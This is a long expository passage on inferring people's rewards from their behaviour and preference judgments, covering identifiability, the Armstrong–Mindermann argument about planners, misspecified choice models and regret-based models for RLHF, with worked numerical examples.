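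Judgments between two outputs can determine more about the reward than behaviour does. Skalse and colleagues consider people who compare arbitrary fragments of behaviour, including a single step against nothing. If their errors follow noisy rationality with a known β, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every step that can occur. The errors must have exactly that form, because the size of each difference in reward is inferred from the error rate. If people compare only complete episodes, their comparisons cannot rule out some changes to the reward by potential shaping.

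Reward models for chatbots have a similar limit. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt wouldn't change the model's predictions of their choices. The scores can rank answers to a tax question, but they can't show whether people liked the best one more than the best poem written for another prompt.

### Ways to determine the reward, and what they cost

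One remedy is to watch the same person under different conditions. In the two-state example, suppose the environment changes so that going leads to state 2 only half the time and otherwise leaves the person in state 1. Before the change, going at once beat waiting a step by 0.1 under both sets of rewards. After it, the lead grows to only 0.18 with the original rewards, but to 1 with the shaped rewards, because the change halves her risk of endless misery. Someone who chooses noisily would then go noticeably more often under the shaped rewards, so we could tell the two sets of rewards apart.

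Cao and colleagues prove that policies from two environments determine the reward function up to an added constant, provided that the environments differ sufficiently in how actions lead from one situation to the next and that some reward function fits both policies. Two different discount factors can also be enough. So can a known deadline, because the way people's behaviour changes as it approaches helps separate immediate rewards from later ones.

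The proof requires that the person wants the same things in both environments and that we know β. In practice, if the environments are too similar, a small error in the estimated policy becomes a large error in the reward. Someone also has to collect the additional data. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose the conditions under which an expert demonstrates a task. Their method learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. This suits a robotics lab, where researchers can change an object's weight between trials, or a driving simulator, where they can make the road icy, but they can't rerun a person's career under different rules.

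Economists more often fix the reward of one *anchor action* in each situation, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Kang shows that the policy then determines all the other rewards. He calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent.

That is fair if we only want to predict behaviour in the same environment. But in the two-state example, state 2 has only one action, so that action has to be the anchor. Setting its reward to 0 recovers the original rewards, but only by assuming that state 2 is painless, which is what we wanted to find out. An anchor is more convincing when separate evidence supports it. In medicine, for instance, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using records of how patients fared under standard care. Even then, we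 have to assume that the recorded outcomes measure what the doctors or patients cared about.

Decisions made under uncertainty provide further information. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If the doctor starts treating at 10%, then c is 0.1, and she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

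We can find the doctor's threshold only if we see her decide uncertain cases on both sides of it. If every patient arrived with a perfect test result, she would treat all those with heart attacks and nobody else. Her decisions would show that she wants to be right, but not which mistake she fears more, because every value of c between 0 and 1 would fit them. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can recover c in this case, however many decisions it is given.

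Uncertainty can help us learn the preferences of even imperfect doctors. A doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate will make worse decisions than her colleagues, but she still has a threshold given the information she uses. Laidlaw and Russell show that we can recover this threshold if we know what she is ignoring, and under extra conditions even if we have only a list of what she might be ignoring. They assume that the observer knows how likely a heart attack is given each set of symptoms, and that the doctor minimizes her expected loss. They also assume that she would always rather be right than wrong, which her decisions alone could not establish.

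### Why a good fit proves little

The maximum-entropy model can exactly fit any policy that gives every action some chance, so a perfect fit to someone's behaviour does not show that the person is noisily rational. With β = 1, it is enough to set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. For the commuter, that means −0.13 for cycling on a dry day (ln 0.88) and −2.12 for the bus (ln 0.12). These rewards reproduce her behaviour exactly, without any planning.

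The same trick works for someone who is drunk, or who picks the option on the left nine times in ten. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that when people don't choose as the model assumes, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the one they actually have.

Noisy rationality can fail to fit a person's choices if the analyst restricts the reward function, for example to a few features. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports simulations of people with known biases. Short-sighted planners were easy to fit, but noisy rationality did not fit some strongly optimistic or pessimistic planners with any of the reward functions tried. A bad fit is therefore evidence against the combination of the model and the analyst's choice of features. A good fit is only weak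 evidence for either, since it did not guarantee in these simulations that the method could recover the true reward.

Data from a second environment test the model better. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, there may be no reward function that fits the person's policies in both environments, so the model can now fail. If it does, either the person isn't noisily rational or they want different things in the two environments, and we still have to work out which.

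### When the person's rationality is unknown

So far we have assumed a choice model and inferred the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if we have to infer both. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. Noisy rationality is one planner. Another might be noisy rationality that ignores everything more than a week away. The observer knows the person's policy π completely and looks for a compatible pair, a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

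They prove (Theorem 1) that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner returns the observed policy whatever reward function it is given. They also prove that any planner that can produce the observed policy does so for some reward function.

The person who lost at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, wanted to lose and played well, or only wanted to keep her bishops on the board. Watching her in more games or in other parts of her life wouldn't show which, because the theorem holds even though π already includes what she would do in every situation. This differs from potential shaping, which a second environment can resolve.

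Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three extreme pairs, which they call degenerate. Suppose the commuter takes the bus on a dry Tuesday.

- *She wants nothing.* The reward is 0 for everything, and the planner produces her policy regardless. She takes the bus because that is what she does.
- *She is perfectly rational.* The reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Every slip and every missed bus was exactly what she wanted.
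- *She is perfectly anti-rational.* The reward is −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Her whole life consists of things she wants to avoid.

All three predict her behaviour without error, but they are useless to anyone who wants to help her. An assistant that believed she wanted nothing would have no reason to act, and one that believed she was perfectly rational could only help her repeat her mistakes.

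A less artificial compatible pair reverses both the person's real planner, p, and their real reward function, R. The new planner, −p, flips the sign of every reward it receives and then does what p would do. When −p is combined with −R, the two flips cancel, so the policy is the same. For example, a man who visits his mother every Sunday may love her and plan his week sensibly, or he may hate every visit and have a planner that reliably chooses what he hates. An assistant that adopted the second explanation would try to keep him away from her.

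The same reversal appears in statistics. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies comparisons from several experts, each with a separate β that can be negative for someone who systematically prefers the worse option. Even unlimited comparisons determine the rewards only up to a shift and a rescaling, and the scale factor can be negative. If we reverse the sign of every reward and every β, reliable experts become contrarians and vice versa, and the model fits the data just as well.

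The usual measure of how much a machine could lose by acting on the wrong pair is *regret*, the difference between the most reward it could have collected for the person and what it did collect. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

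The reversed reward, −R, shows why. Suppose that the available policies score between −10 and 10 under R. Following the policy that scores 10 gives the machine no regret if R is right, but a regret of 20 if −R is right. Following a policy that scores 0 gives it a regret of 10 either way. The two regrets always add up to 20, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. This is a worst case, and most people would think R much more likely than −R, but the man's behaviour gives them no reason to think so without an assumption about the planner.

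### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a preference for simplicity would not rule out the anti-rational commuter, even though that explanation looks contrived. Theorem 1 alone shouldn't trouble a scientist much, because infinitely many curves also pass through any set of points, and scientists deal with that by choosing a simple one.

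Simplicity here means *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question. Given any compatible pair, a program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes one more instruction. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But given the policy, a program needs only a few more lines to output an extreme pair. For the perfectly rational commuter, these lines are "pick the action with the highest reward" and "the reward is 1 if the policy takes this action, otherwise 0". The extreme pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Reversing a sensible pair takes two changes of sign, so the pair and its reversal are about equally simple.

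Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a pair people would accept as reasonable has to be much more complex than the extreme pairs, because it contains information that the policy lacks. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how much of each price was bias, and why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a classic lottery puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So judgments of who was irrational, and by how much, must depend on more than the policy.

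This last step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. It is hard to prove because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and such a definition would come close to solving the whole problem. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the extreme pairs over the reasonable one. If it is wrong, the reasonable pair may be as simple as the extreme ones, but its reversal remains an alternative explanation.

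The argument also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the correct pair and every other pair takes a million characters. The shortest programs for the same output in any two languages differ in length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as changing a sign or finding a maximum take little code. Defining a reasonable language in general is an open problem, and their definition covers only the operations their argument needs. Ordinary programming languages meet it, and there is little reason to base a theory of human values on a language that needs pages of code to change a sign.

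The constant deserves more attention than the choice of language. If we turn program length into a prior in the standard way, each extra bit halves the probability, so a pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. Two pairs that are "about equally simple" can therefore have very different probabilities. This might make the sensible pair much more likely than its reversal, if the sensible one is slightly shorter. But the argument doesn't guarantee that it is, since a program can describe the reversed pair directly, without starting from the sensible one. And if the sensible pair needs thousands of extra bits to describe people's biases, a few bits would not make it more likely than the extreme pairs.

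Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A penalty on running time would count against the perfectly rational commuter's planner, which has to run the policy once for every possible action. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this with a planner that recognizes this kind of reward function and runs the policy just once. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the commuter who wants nothing, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the perfectly rational one. If we require the two to be equally complex, we can still use one extreme pair for half of all situations and another for the rest.

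### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People work out what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they did not learn from observation alone. These are called *normative assumptions* because they concern which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. Laidlaw and Russell's premise that the doctor would rather be right than wrong is one such assumption, and is enough to rule out the anti-rational doctor. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would resolve the remaining ambiguity.

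Armstrong suggests learning the assumptions from people, and describes the problem of learning values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". In the online essay *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he points out that people usually agree on whether someone is angry, and on whether being drunk makes people less rational. If a system could extract the rules behind such judgments, it could apply them to anyone.

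A commenter on the essay objects that this only moves the problem, because the method people use to infer one another's preferences is no more identifiable from behaviour than the preferences are. What people say about mistakes is also behaviour, so the policy already includes it. Treating "I was drunk" as evidence about the planner, rather than as just another thing people say, requires a normative assumption. Armstrong agrees that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting preferences, but he doesn't think either is hopeless, because we can look at more than behaviour.

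The commenter gives the example of Alice, a poker player who holds a very strong hand against Bob and calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but the calculations behind it differ, and someone who could inspect them could tell which explanation was right. This is easy for a short computer program with well-named variables. For a brain, we would need to know which activity represents the cards, Bob or a wish, and the commenter doubts that neuroscience is close to that.

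The proposal also assumes that shared judgments are correct. Another objection in the discussion is that people can agree about what someone values and still be wrong, because they lack information or haven't thought about it enough. Armstrong replies that these judgments are part of what defines human values, so there is no separate fact that could make them wrong. Someone who accepts this still has to decide whose judgments to use where cultures disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann report, for example, that American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently.

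Another approach is to learn people's biases from many tasks. If we know what someone wants in some tasks, we can work out her planner there and use it to infer her rewards in the others. This assumes that she makes the same kinds of mistakes in every task, and that somebody has correctly stated her rewards in some of them. The study of tennis serves did something similar by assuming that the players wanted to win. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe as promising a method that starts from noisy rationality and adjusts a flexible planner until it fits a systematically irrational agent. This method assumes that the real planner is closer to noisy rationality than to its reversal. The assumptions behind both methods are plausible, but behaviour can't confirm them.

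Some recent work makes weaker assumptions about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still finding out what she likes. Her early choices can be poor guides to her reward function, but the model assumes that her estimate of it converges to the truth at some minimum rate. Using this model would produce wrong inferences about the reward function of someone who settled into a habit that is bad for her.

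Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, set a limit on how far each of several demonstrators might fall short of the best possible performance, rather than modelling their errors. They keep every reward function that is consistent with all of these limits. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set, and under certain conditions the remaining reward functions come close to those that would make an ideal demonstrator's behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to ideal. A tight limit excludes the reversed reward, because the demonstrators would be performing terribly under that reward. But the analyst has to supply the limits, and if they are too tight, they exclude the true reward as well, while very loose limits exclude almost nothing.

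A third reply is that many apparent biases are sensible ways of using a limited mind. A *resource-rational* model assumes that people make the best use of their time and brainpower. A chess player who looks only two moves ahead may be playing as well as she can with a reasonable amount of effort. This assumption would greatly reduce the number of possible planners and exclude the one that always picks the worst move. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this possibility but expect it to be extremely difficult in practice. Many biases look efficient only in the environment in which humans evolved, and treating them as efficient there assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann reject. The model also requires an estimate of how much effort thinking takes. Without one, we can't tell whether a player who looks two moves ahead finds it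 hard to look further or doesn't care much about winning.

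## Errors from a wrong model of how people choose

An analyst can't tell from behaviour which choice model is right, so they have to assume one. Every model is wrong about real people in some way, a mismatch researchers call *misspecification*. For example, noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, so it doesn't fit someone who gives in to the same temptation every day. If she chooses the worse option more often than the better one, the model assigns the worse option a higher utility, and the analyst mistakes her weakness for something she values.

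### The donut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, study a simulated walker called Alice, who takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian cafe but stops to eat at a donut shop on the way. Another branch of the same shop was closer to her starting point. No set of preferences would lead an optimal planner to take this walk, because she would have gone to the closer branch if she wanted a donut and kept walking if she wanted the cafe.

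Her walk does make sense under *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The number k sets how impatient the person is. People who discount like this change their minds as rewards get closer. They may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but take $100 now over $110 tomorrow.

Suppose that k = 1, and that a donut is worth 6 to Alice and a meal at the cafe 12. She starts 5 steps from the nearer donut shop, 6 from the other one and 8 from the cafe. At the start, the nearest donut is worth 6/6 = 1 to her and the cafe 12/9 = 1.33, so she heads for the cafe. When she reaches the door of the second shop, the donut is worth 6 and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth only 12/3 = 4, so she buys the donut. Alice is *naive*, because she planned her walk as if she would feel the same at the door as she did at the start. Beth has the same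 tastes but is *sophisticated*. She foresees the temptation and takes a 10-step route that avoids it, because at the start the cafe is worth 12/11 = 1.09 by that route, which is still more than the nearest donut.

To explain Alice's walk, Evans and colleagues' program tries many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise, and calculates how probable each one makes the walk. With the numbers above, this single walk implies that the cafe is worth more than 9 to her, or she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and less than 18, or she would have resisted the donuts at the door. A program that assumes optimal planning with random errors can explain her walk only by treating her as very erratic.

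The two approaches lead to different conclusions from three walks by one person, two ending at a donut shop and one, by Beth's detour, at the cafe. The optimal-planning model infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The model with time-inconsistency gives a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, although she ate there only once.

A false belief could also explain Beth's detour. Suppose the detour passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. An analyst who assumes she knew it was closed would rule this out. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes people have full knowledge would infer that this person likes going for walks. It might also infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords likes resetting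 them.

To check whether their program's inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to judge the same walks. In one experiment, 120 participants first saw the walker go to the cafe twice and learned that she knew the area. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, 71 participants wrote their own explanations without this background. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked temptation lower, because it explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

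In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three walks, and 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error is 7 points, so this doesn't establish that most people would agree with the program. It does show that people don't simply count choices, because someone who did would have answered "donuts". Agreement with human judges is also an imperfect standard, and Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to it.

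Another simulation by Steinhardt and Evans shows how an estimate of someone's values can change while she is still making a mistake. A woman has nine days to write a paper. Working has a utility of −1 for her, waiting has a utility of 0, and finishing brings a reward that shrinks very slightly each day. An optimal planner would do the work on the first day or not at all, but she puts it off until the last possible day. After six days, the model with random errors assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it, so an assistant using that model might remove the paper from her calendar. When she finally writes it, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because random error is now the model's best explanation for the delay. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the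 paper.

### The wrong set of options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Her choice is no evidence of how she would rank the packets, because she saw only one. More data would make the error worse. If she buys the same packet on each of ten trips, the utility gap that best fits the two-option formula is infinite.

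Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person took the best route she knew of, and a robot inferred from her choice how much she minded lava and long walks. They compared how well the robot did for her when it assumed the right set of known routes and when it assumed a wrong one.

For each kind of error, the wrong set caused no loss in at least half of the 24 trials. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's set contained every route the person had considered plus a better one she had missed. It was 2.06 when the robot's set also left out some routes she had considered. A few very large losses, the worst of them 24.7, account for much of this second average, so its exact size means little.

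These disasters can happen when the robot is wrong about which options the person considered. Suppose she knows only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. The robot assumes she chose from a set that includes her route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the route she rejected. Her route is the worst in that set, so the robot infers that she likes lava and long walks, the opposite of the truth.

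Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large set of options. If the set includes everything the person considered, it will normally include something worse than what she chose, so the robot can't infer the exact opposite of her real preferences. But this works only if she considered at least two options. The peanut shopper considered one, and the robot went wrong because it assumed a larger set.

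Some errors about which options a person considered do no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove this for cases where the person would make the same choice from the true set of options as from the assumed set, and where the two sets are equally likely to have been the other way around. Swapping the sets then turns every loss into an equal gain. Developers can't count on this symmetry, because an analyst with a full list of the options is more likely to overestimate what people noticed than to underestimate it. In a test with a more realistic bias, the person took the word "goal" to mean that her route had to end there. The only such routes she considered went through lava, but the robot assumed that she had also considered and rejected a safe route that ended elsewhere. This wrong assumption caused a loss of 0.67.

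### Short records of long plans

A student spends 99 evenings on dull exercises to pass an exam on day 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a model on which she enjoys dull exercises is correct on 99 days out of 100. A model on which she is studying for the exam could be correct on all 100, but only if its details are also right. If it wrongly predicts that she will take two evenings off, it is only 98% accurate. An algorithm that selects models by predictive accuracy would then choose the model that is wrong about her values. That model would also predict that she will carry on with the exercises after someone offers her a shortcut to the qualification.

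One objection is that the details of her behaviour would reveal the plan. Someone studying for an exam concentrates on weak topics and checks the syllabus, while someone who enjoys exercises for their own sake has no reason to. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they cite a precedent against it. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet the language models that best predicted the next word had mostly treated text as a simple sequence. The tree structure mattered only in cases too rare to affect the models' scores much.

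The problem is harder because most available data consist of short records of many people rather than long histories of a few. Steinhardt and Evans compare this with polling a new sample of voters after a candidate's speech. If her support rises by two points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have done so while 4% left. Similarly, two people who act differently on a given evening may have different aims or be at different stages of the same plan. Large internet companies do follow individuals for years, but mainly online. Their records might show the student reading course notes every night, but not the exam or the job it led to.

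### People who are still learning what they like

Some people don't yet know what they want. A newcomer to a film site may try several genres before she settles on thrillers, and a model that assumes fixed tastes will count her experiments as preferences. How much an observer can infer about her preferences depends on how she learns, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves results for two cases.

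In the first, she is a *no-regret learner*, meaning her average regret per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can track her favourite by assuming it is always her most recent choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, someone who followed these guesses would accumulate at most 1 more unit of regret than she does.

But the observer can't recover the rest of her reward function. A viewer who watches only thrillers has no regret if thrillers are the only films she enjoys, and none if she likes all genres equally. Her record is the same in both cases, so any estimate will be badly wrong in one of them, however long the record. A site that has run out of thrillers to suggest would need to know which case is true.

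In the second case, she chooses by noisy rationality, using her current estimates of how much she likes each genre, and these estimates converge to the truth. The observer can now also infer how much she likes her less preferred genres, by counting how often she has chosen each one and taking logarithms, as in the 8-in-10 calculation.

Suppose β = 1 and, once she knows her tastes, she picks thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%. The true gap between comedies and documentaries is ln 2 = 0.69. If she spread her first 30 films evenly over the three genres, we would expect about 24 comedies and 17 documentaries after 100 films, which gives an estimated gap of only 0.34. After 1,000 films, we would expect 204 and 107, which gives 0.65. The paper proves that this method's average error shrinks towards zero as the record grows, as long as the observer knows β. The guarantee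 is weak for options she rarely chooses, because a small error in a small frequency greatly changes its logarithm.

The second assumption is strong. Noisy rationality isn't a theory of how people explore, as the paper acknowledges, and someone who followed it perfectly would need to know her own rewards exactly. We don't yet know whether similar guarantees hold for people with more realistic limits.

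### How wrong the model can be

No choice model will be exactly right, so it matters greatly whether a nearly right model leads to nearly right values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one. They measure the model's error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average of ln(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions the person takes. The divergence is zero for a perfect model. If a commuter cycles on 80% of days and the model predicts 73%, it is 0.013.

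The discouraging theorem applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a dial. For any dataset and any choice model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every situation, but the squared error between their true reward and the estimate exceeds half of the largest possible value.

The proof adds a quirk to how people choose, exactly where the data are. Suppose we see someone turn a heating dial to its maximum and infer that she likes heat. People who love the cold might be a billion times more likely than we assume to choose a setting in a tiny range that includes the maximum. If the range is narrow enough, this quirk barely changes their overall behaviour, but the one action we saw falls within the range. Someone who knew about the quirk would conclude that she loves the cold. Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial,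 and there is little reason to expect people's quirks to coincide with the points in a dataset.

The encouraging theorem rules out such spikes by assuming *log-concavity*. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2/c) × divergence,

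where the divergence is now an average over the situations the person actually meets.

The argument is simplest with unlimited data. The fit of the assumed model, plotted against the reward parameters, is a hill with a single peak at the estimated reward. At the true reward, the fit falls short of perfect by exactly the divergence. No fit can be better than perfect, so the peak is higher than the fit at the true reward by at most the divergence. Because the hill curves strongly, a small difference in height means that the estimate is close to the true reward. If the divergence halves, so does the bound on the squared error, and the bound on the error falls by about 30%.

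Log-concavity can fail even when people behave sensibly. In a small example by Hong and colleagues, going up from the middle of a grid has a value of θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, where θ is the unknown reward. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If someone goes up, the likelihood therefore has one peak at low θ and another at high θ, and a slight error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

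The condition also fails whenever the data leave the reward undetermined, as with potential shaping, because a range of rewards then fits the data equally well. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the correct choice model would recover the true reward from the same data. Reward models for chatbots don't meet the condition either. Swapping two units inside a neural network changes its parameters but not its scores, so several separate parameter settings always fit the data equally well.

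Even where the theorem applies, the bound it gives can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues show that if the model is wrong only about how much a person discounts the future, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. But for a grid with five actions and rewards of up to 3, if the model assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person's is 0.97, their formula guarantees only that the divergence is at most 500.

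Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. In three simulated grids, the person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal with an unknown reward. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad whose location the algorithm has to infer. The results were also similar for simulated players who were still learning the game.

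Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the imitated behaviour, which steadily improved the estimate of the landing pad's position. This is encouraging, but the algorithm had only one number to infer, and each change brought the model closer to how people actually played. In practice, researchers might correct one bias in a model but leave another that had partly cancelled it out.

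Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate ask which mistakes in the choice model still leave the analyst with a reward function whose best policy is right, rather than measuring the distance between rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that an analyst who assumes people always act optimally has no room for error. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about people in many ways and still get the right best policy, and the maximum-entropy model falls somewhere in between. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for people who give every action some chance, assuming noisy rationality works exactly when a person's most likely actions in each situation are the ones that are best for her. A wrong β does no harm, even if the analyst wants to rank all policies correctly.

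This supports the use of noisy rationality for people whose errors are frequent but unsystematic. Someone who picks the best option 51% of the time passes the test even if the model predicted 99%. But someone who picks it 49% of the time fails, and so does Alice at the door of the donut shop. The divergence between 51% and 49% is only 0.0008, so a model can be very accurate by the measure of Hong and colleagues and still get the best action wrong. This error matters little if the two options are almost equally good, but a lot if the person cares about the difference and chooses badly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces this pass-or-fail test with a graded one, giving necessary and sufficient conditions for keeping the error in the reward below a chosen threshold.

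### Better models of people

If a more accurate choice model usually leads to better estimates, one remedy is to find out how people judge behaviour. When people compare two short clips of a robot or a game, most algorithms assume that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward, with some noise. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the *partial return* and argue that it ignores where the clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape, and the second shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet. The second clip has the higher partial return because it contains no scrape, but most people would surely prefer the first.

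Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which here means how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, this is

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that someone could still collect from a given point.

Suppose a delivery van is 5 steps from its destination and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives. In one clip, the van drives two steps closer, and in the other, it drives two steps further away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

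An algorithm that reads such judgments as partial returns will learn a measure of how good each decision was and treat it as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. In the van example, the algorithm would assign a reward of 0 to steps towards the destination and −2 to steps away from it, although the true reward for every step is −1. This is potential shaping again, with V as the potential, so the learned rewards may be misleading once a road closes.

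Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited judgments based on regret always determine the best policies, whereas judgments based on partial return may not. Suppose people make no errors, and a gamble pays either 11 or −10 with equal chances, while the safe option pays 0. People who compare outcomes rank winning above safety and safety above losing, and they would do the same if the win paid only 9, which would make the gamble a bad one. People who compare decisions would switch from the gamble to the safe option. Judgments based on partial return can also fail to identify the best policy in tasks that can end early, even when the judgments are noisy. Adding 2 to the reward for each of the van's steps leaves every comparison of equally long clips unchanged, but the van would then earn 1 for each step and do best by never arriving.

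To test the model on people, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site the rules of a delivery game and asked them to compare clips from it. The regret model predicted the workers' judgments better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better driving. But the regret model assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is plausible in a simple game they have just learned and less so in surgery or company strategy. The choice between the two models makes little difference to most chatbot training today, because raters compare single answers rather than sequences of decisions. It would matter more for training systems on tasks with many steps.

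### Getting people to fit the model

The other remedy is to keep the model and change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of doing this in the delivery game. The first displays each clip's partial return or regret next to it. The second trains people to calculate one or the other. The third only changes the wording of the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

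Displaying the numbers and training people each made people's judgments fit the intended model significantly better than those of a control group. Changing the question had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant for partial return but not for regret. The display experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the other experiments had only nine or ten per group, so the smaller effects are uncertain. Displaying the numbers is impossible in practice, because a developer would already need to know the reward function to calculate them.

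A better fit between people's answers and the assumed model did not always lead to a better reward function. People taught to judge by partial return did so, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed worse than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return, which can leave the best policy undetermined. In a version of the game with chance events, one question was designed to make people consider where each path left the van. It significantly shifted their answers towards regret, although it was meant to encourage a different model. Training people to calculate regret in one game did not carry over to their judgments in another, perhaps because the training had tired them out.

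One objection to this method is that if raters answer differently when a developer rewords the question, the values learned from their answers partly reflect the wording. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves, and that every interface influences answers. Asking "Which path do you prefer?" is also a choice of wording, and it leaves each rater to decide what to judge.

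This is a good defence in the delivery game, where the researchers taught everyone the same reward function and could check the result against it. It is weaker for questions about honesty or kindness, where nobody has the right answers to check against. If training leads raters to ignore something they care about because the model doesn't include it, their answers will fit the model better, and the developer will lose the poor fit that might have revealed the problem.

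## Whether a recorded choice expresses a settled value

Noisy rationality assumes that a person's utilities exist before anyone asks her a question, and that her answers reflect them with some error. A better choice model can correct for the error, but it can't help if she had no view until someone asked. It also helps little if she chose out of duty or politeness and the analyst takes her choice to show what she likes. It is easier to test whether she had a settled view than whether she chose for those reasons, because a researcher can ask her again.

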